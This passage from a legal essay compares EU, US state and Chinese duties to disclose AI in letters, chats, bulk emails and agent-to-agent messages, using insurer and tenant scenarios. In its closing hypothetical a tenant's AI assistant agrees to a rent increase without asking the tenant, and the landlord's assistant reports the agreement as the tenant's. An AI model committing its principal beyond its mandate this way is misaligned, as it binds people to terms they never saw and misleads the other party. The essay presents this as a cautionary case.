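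China does have a binding duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but it covers a different kind of service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures on human-like services, in force since 15 July, apply to AI that simulates a personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers must tell users that they are not talking to a real person. If users show signs of dependence, providers must also remind them after every two hours of continuous use how long they have been using the service. Serious violations carry fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if they endanger someone's life or health and cause harm.

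The Measures expressly exclude customer service and work assistants that provide no such interaction. They therefore don't normally cover a Chinese insurer's claims agent or an agent that drafts letters for the insurer's handlers. China's labelling rules may still apply to either agent if it is offered to the public.

### When naming the principal does harm

A company that sends an agent to do business has little claim to anonymity, but a private person may have a strong one. Someone who has left a violent partner might use an agent to ask about flats without revealing their identity. A tenant who fears eviction if the landlord finds out might have an agent ask the council whether the landlord has a licence.

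People can make such enquiries anonymously by phone. The European Commission's passage on naming the principal has no exception for these enquiries, so a provider that followed it literally could expose these users to people they have good reason to avoid.

One compromise would work like a car number plate, which lets the authorities find the registered keeper without showing the name to other drivers. An agent could give the letting agency a reference number and say that it acts for a private customer, while its provider keeps the customer's name and releases it only under a legal procedure. In the Matplotlib case, such a number could have let someone reach the operator without publishing a name that angry strangers might use.

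The drawback is that this creates a central record of who asked an agent to contact whom. A hacker could steal it, and a government could search it for critics or journalists' sources. Providers could reduce the risk by deleting records of simple enquiries after a few weeks, but a victim who discovered the harm later would then find no record. People who run an agent on their own computer would have no provider to hold the record, so a platform that lets such agents post would have to verify the account holder itself.

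Whether a recipient needs the name of the person or company an agent acts for depends on what the agent asks for. A letting agency can answer a question about rent without a name, but needs one before it holds a flat. The plumber needs one before buying parts or driving to Mill Lane. A sensible rule for private customers would therefore let the agent withhold the name until the recipient is about to spend money, hand over personal data or take on an obligation, and require it then. An agent acting for a company could name the company in its first message, as the insurer's agent should have done when it asked for the repair.

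## Mixed workflows tested under three legal systems

A single message can raise several of these questions. An agent may draft it, a handler may glance at it, software may send it at night, and the recipient's own agent may answer it. The table gives the likely legal answer for eight such workflows. It assumes that the insurer bought its agent from a software firm and, in China, uses an AI service open to the public. No US state has a relevant rule for every case, so the US column names the state whose law best fits each case.

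| Workflow | EU | US state | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The handler rewrites the claims letter | No interaction notice | Colorado: the insurer explains the AI's role if the agent's figure influenced the payout | The AI service labels its draft, and the handler owes nothing for a private letter |
| The handler clicks "approve" after ten seconds | The agent's provider probably owes the claimant an interaction notice | Colorado: the insurer explains the AI's role | As above |
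| Ten minutes' silence counts as approval | The provider owes the claimant an interaction notice | Colorado: the insurer explains the AI's role | As above |
| A support chat alternates between AI and a person | The provider must disclose the AI's own messages | California: a large business must disclose AI that customers are likely to take for a person | The chat service labels the text or the chat window |
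| The insurer sends 5,000 sales emails from one template | The provider probably owes a notice if AI writes part of each email and answers replies | Maine: the insurer gives notice if customers may think a person is writing to them | The AI service labels its output, and the insurer declares AI only if the mailing counts as publishing |
| A private assistant writes to a friend | The provider owes the friend a notice if the assistant sends the message itself | No duty found | The service labels its text, and the user owes nothing |
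| A private assistant writes to a landlord | The provider owes the landlord the same notice | No duty found | As above |
| Only the recipient's agent reads and answers | No notice, unless a person is likely to read the message | No duty found | Probably no duty to either person |

The table leaves out the machine-readable mark that the EU requires from the provider in every row except possibly the last. The Colorado and California rules start on 1 January 2027. Colorado exempts many insurers, so this claimant may get no explanation.

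### The handler rewrites the letter

Suppose the handler opens the policy, works through the claim, rewrites the letter from scratch and answers the claimant's replies. In the EU, the agent's provider owes the claimant no interaction notice, because the claimant communicates only with the handler. The duty would begin if the agent itself answered the claimant's next email.

In Colorado, disclosure depends on how the AI affected the decision, regardless of who wrote the text. The version of the law that the Senate amended on 6 May 2026, published by the Colorado General Assembly, applies only if the AI's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by recommending a figure. If the handler keeps the agent's figure of 5,500, the insurer must explain the AI's role within 30 days, even if the handler thoroughly rewrote the letter. The insurer must also give the claimant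 a simple way to ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds of personal data it used.

If the handler ignores the agent's figure and calculates the payout from the policy, the duty probably does not arise. The case is harder if the handler sees the agent's figure of 5,500 first and then arrives at 5,600, because even the handler may not know whether that figure influenced the result.

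The Senate version also excludes AI that only summarises information for a person to review, without producing anything like a score or a recommendation. If the agent's summary leaves out the claimant's photographs and the handler cuts the payout as a result, the insurer may owe no explanation, even though the AI changed the outcome.

China's Measures have no exception for text that a person has reviewed or rewritten. The service labels its draft, and the handler will probably delete that label while rewriting. The Measures forbid only malicious deletion and don't specify how much rewriting turns AI text into the handler's own.

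The deception argument supports the EU's answer, because the claimant correctly believes that a handler wrote the letter. Colorado's rule is better for a claimant who wants to contest the sum, because it covers the part of the AI's work that cost the claimant money.

### Approval after ten seconds

An adult reads about 40 words in ten seconds, enough for a very short letter but not for the policy as well. The European Commission does not accept quick approval as review of a published text. If the same standard applies to letters, the agent's provider must give the claimant an interaction notice when the letter arrives, and only a real check would have removed that duty.

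Clicking "approve" without proper review does not seem enough to make the recipient's contact with AI indirect, because the review requirement would otherwise achieve little. No court has settled the point, and the insurer has a reasonable counterargument. The European Commission also treats contact as indirect if the output reaches the recipient through "another person disseminating the content", and that passage does not mention review. A handler who clicks "approve" does pass the letter on, however carelessly.

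Legislators could write a clearer rule, and two US proposals show how. Florida's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), which did not become law, would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI before reducing a payment, and a handler could not have done this in ten seconds. According to a Florida Senate analysis, denial letters would also have included contact details, an identifier for the person who decided, and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

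A 2025 proposal published by the Wisconsin Legislature would instead have required disability insurers to disclose the use of AI at any stage of reviewing a claim, "even if a human later reviewed" it. This is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge how good the human review was, but the Florida bill would have done more for a claimant whose payout was wrong.

Colorado requires notice after the ten-second click, just as after a rewrite. It also lets the claimant ask for reconsideration. In the Senate version, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence and "not default to the system output". The handler's click would not meet these requirements, but they apply only if the claimant asks for reconsideration.

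### Approval by silence

Now suppose that handlers have ten minutes to stop a draft before the software sends it. This is the easiest of the three letters to decide under EU law, because the European Commission does not accept the "mere possibility" of human intervention as a reason to omit the notice. The provider must give the claimant a notice with the letter unless a handler checks the draft and releases it.

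The handler's silence is poor evidence that anyone looked at a draft. If 200 drafts arrive evenly over an eight-hour day and the handler takes a half-hour lunch, about eight letters will go out even though the handler was away for their entire ten-minute review window.

A provider that builds the timer can comply easily, since the software can detect whether a click or the timer released each letter and label those the timer released. Responsibility is less clear if the insurer adds its own timer to an agent it bought. The insurer may have become the provider of a new system, or the original provider may be at fault for not labelling every letter by default.

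The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may require more than a label here. Companies that fully automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must tell the people affected, and must generally let them have a person reconsider. A payout cut that nobody looked at probably qualifies. European data protection authorities have long held that a token human step does not exempt a decision from this rule, so the ten-second click might qualify too.

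In China, all three letters lead to the same result, because the Measures don't depend on human review and a private letter is not a publication. A claimant whose letter nobody read before it was sent has no right under the Measures to learn that. This is hard to justify on any of the arguments for disclosure, since the claimant is mistaken about who wrote the letter and has no reviewer to hold responsible.

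### When software does the sending

The EU exception covers replies "reviewed and sent by humans". A sensible reading is that a person sends a letter by deciding that this text will go to this recipient, even if ordinary software transmits it later. On that reading, a handler who properly checks a letter at 5 p.m. and decides to send it has sent it, even if the mailing system transmits it at 2 a.m. This is more sensible than a literal reading, which would exclude every email, including one that a person typed alone, because software transmits them all.

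The Commission's guidelines support that reading. They distinguish output that the AI system itself delivers from output that a person passes on, and a timed mailing system is not AI. The exception is harder to apply if the agent controls the mail tool and can still change the text after approval, because the AI may then send a different letter from the one the handler approved.

The facts can also change overnight. If the claimant emails photographs of the floor at 9 p.m., the letter sent at 2 a.m. is based on an outdated file. The guidelines don't limit how long an approval lasts. The insurer could have its software cancel the approval whenever the letter or the claim file changes, which would also keep it from sending a decision it may have to reverse.

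### A support chat that changes hands

Suppose a homeowner asks about a leak in the chat on their insurer's website. An AI answers first. A human handler, Maria, takes over to discuss the photographs, and then the AI returns to arrange a plumber in the same window, still under Maria's name.

In the EU, the provider has to disclose only the AI's own messages. Its duty to the homeowner therefore starts with the AI's first message, stops while Maria writes her own and resumes when the AI returns. For long phone calls, the European Commission suggests reminders after an interruption or when the AI's role changes, and such reminders make sense in a chat too.

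The answer is less clear if Maria chooses from replies the AI suggests. The Commission does not count tools that help staff communicate as direct interaction. But if she picks the top suggestion every time without reading it, the homeowner is in effect talking to the AI, and the problem is the same as with the ten-second click.

According to the text on GovBuddy, California's AB 1609 requires the disclosure "in the medium" the chatbot uses, so the insurer could not put it only in its terms or a later email. Keeping Maria's name on the AI's messages would probably also break the ban on representing a chatbot as human. If the homeowner asks for a person, that person must provide "direct customer service" or support, so the insurer may not meet the request if Maria joins but only approves the AI's drafts.

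California's older bot law matters only if the chat turns to selling. The law firm Proskauer wrote that virtual customer-service assistants presumably fall outside it, but that a chat about an existing order can turn into a sales pitch. The insurer's AI might make such a pitch by offering extra cover after booking the plumber. Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove intent to deceive.

A direct question is also hard to answer in a chat that alternates between a person and an AI. If the homeowner asks "Are you a real person?" while Maria is typing, "yes" is true, but it becomes misleading when the AI returns. Under EU law, the AI should then correct the impression. Utah's duty to answer does not cover insurance, but a retailer there could face the same question. The Utah Legislature's text refers to whether "the interaction" is with a human or AI, so the safest answer is that it is with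 both.

People can also mistake Maria for a machine. China's Measures let a service put its label on the chat interface instead of on each message, so the label may stay up while she writes. A homeowner who thinks software is answering may not bother to explain that an elderly parent is living in the flooded house. The Measures prohibit harming others' lawful interests through improper labelling, but it is doubtful whether leaving the label up would count.

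The EU's approach fits the deception argument best because it takes account of each change of author. The insurer could comply by giving the AI its own name and colour in the chat window, which would also show when Maria had joined.

### 5,000 emails from one template

Suppose an AI writes an offer of pipe insurance, a marketing manager checks it carefully, and the insurer uses it as a template for emails to 5,000 customers. If ordinary software inserts only the name, address and price, the manager has in effect read every email. The provider probably doesn't have to give an interaction notice as long as staff answer the replies.

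The answer changes if AI writes a different sentence for each customer, such as "After the flood in your hall last March, you know how fast water spreads." The EU exception covers AI outputs that a person has reviewed. Each email now contains a new output, and the manager has read one email out of 5,000. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take almost 42 hours.

The manager could read a sample instead. But if 100 randomly chosen emails contain no errors, up to about 3% of the whole batch, or around 150 emails, could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Some might mention a flood that never happened, for example. Sampling is useful quality control, but it is hard to call it a review of the 4,900 unread emails.

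The provider's duty to each customer would start when the customer receives the email, at least if the AI answers replies. An email that accepts no replies might need no notice, no matter how misleading the sentence about the flood is.

The insurer itself probably does not have to add a content label to the emails. They go to a fixed list of 5,000 named customers, so they are probably not "published". The European Commission also excludes advertising from the rule on public-interest text, unless the advertising makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An email warning that old lead pipes endanger children would come closer to needing a label, especially if the insurer also posted it on its website.

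The Maine Legislature's rule works better here because it depends on whether a reasonable consumer may think they are engaging with a person. An offer with a name and a price, signed "Home Insurance Team", looks like a bulk mailing. The sentence about the hall makes the offer look as if somebody remembered this customer. The more convincing the personalisation, the more likely the insurer is to be required to disclose the AI, which is the result the deception argument supports.

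In China, it is unclear whether a bulk email counts as publishing. The user's duty to declare AI applies to content published through services that transmit it online, and the rest of the Measures suggest that this means public platforms. The duty probably doesn't cover an email to a named customer. If the insurer also obtained the text without a visible label, as the Measures allow, none of the 5,000 customers would see a disclosure.

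### A private assistant writes to a friend and a landlord

A tenant asks a personal AI assistant to congratulate a friend on a new job and to ask the landlord to repair the heating. The assistant writes and sends both messages and handles any replies.

The AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when they use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", but it does not exempt the system's provider. In the European Commission's example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes, the sender need not label the pictures, but the provider must still mark them. Similarly, the assistant's provider must ensure that the friend and the landlord are told, from the first message, that they are interacting with AI. This duty does not apply if the tenant properly reads the message and then sends it.

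The personal exemption changes almost nothing for ordinary messages, because deployers have to label only deepfakes and certain published texts. It matters more for pictures. A tenant who sends the landlord a realistic AI-made photograph of mould does not have to label it under the AI Act, though laws against fraud still apply. If the landlord advertises the flat with an AI-made picture of a renovated kitchen, the landlord probably does have to label it, because the Commission treats any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional, which would normally include letting a flat.

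The two messages also need different amounts of review. Ten seconds is plenty for a 20-word greeting, and the tenant is the best judge of whether the congratulations are sincere. But a tenant who spends ten seconds on the message to the landlord could miss that the assistant gave the wrong date for the breakdown or promised access on a day when the tenant will be at work. A rule based only on review time would therefore give the wrong result for one of the two messages.

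The state laws in the table do not help either recipient, because they regulate businesses and the tenant is a private person. In China, the service's label can appear next to the text in the app, where the tenant sees it but the friend does not. For other kinds of service, the Measures require labels suited to how the service works. This requirement might cover a message that an assistant sends directly, but the Measures don't mention such messages.

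EU law treats the friend and the landlord alike, although they have different reasons to want disclosure. The landlord mainly needs to know which tenant is writing and what is broken, and loses little by not knowing that AI phrased the request. The friend may value the congratulations because the tenant took the trouble to write them, but has no right to a notice if the tenant reads the AI's greeting and presses "send". This may still be the right rule, since few people would want a regulator to police private congratulations, and the tenant could still choose to mention the AI.

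### When only the recipient's agent reads the message

Suppose the landlord has an assistant too. It reads the request about the heating, checks the landlord's diary and replies that a plumber will come on Tuesday at nine. The tenant's assistant accepts, and neither person has read any of the messages.

The tenant's assistant is writing to an ordinary email address, and the landlord may well open the message, so the assistant should disclose that it is an AI. If the message is labelled when it is sent, a landlord who opens it a month later still gets the notice in time. The landlord's assistant should also disclose that it is an AI when it replies. Neither provider would owe an interaction notice if both could be certain that only software would read the messages.

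The providers can hardly rely on the exemption from machine-readable marks either, because an email may stay in the landlord's inbox for years. Assistants that correspond through a separate channel that people cannot read would have a much better claim to the exemption.

China's Measures probably don't require notice to either person about the two assistants' exchange. The Measures contain no express exception for messages between agents, but explicit labels are meant for people to perceive, and neither person has published anything. Maine's law would not apply even if a business were involved, as long as no consumer was misled by reading the messages.

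The deception argument is weak while nobody reads the messages, but both people will rely on the outcome. Suppose the landlord's assistant adds that the rent will rise by 40 euros a month, the tenant's assistant replies, "That is fine," and the landlord's assistant reports that the tenant has agreed. The landlord now wrongly believes that the tenant considered the increase, and labels on emails that neither of them opened won't correct that belief.

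A more useful disclosure would appear in the report to the landlord: "The tenant's AI assistant accepted the increase, and the tenant may not have seen it." The landlord could then ask the tenant directly. EU law does not clearly require such a report. Even a perfect one would reach the landlord only after the tenant's assistant had accepted, so the assistant should have asked the tenant before agreeing to pay more.
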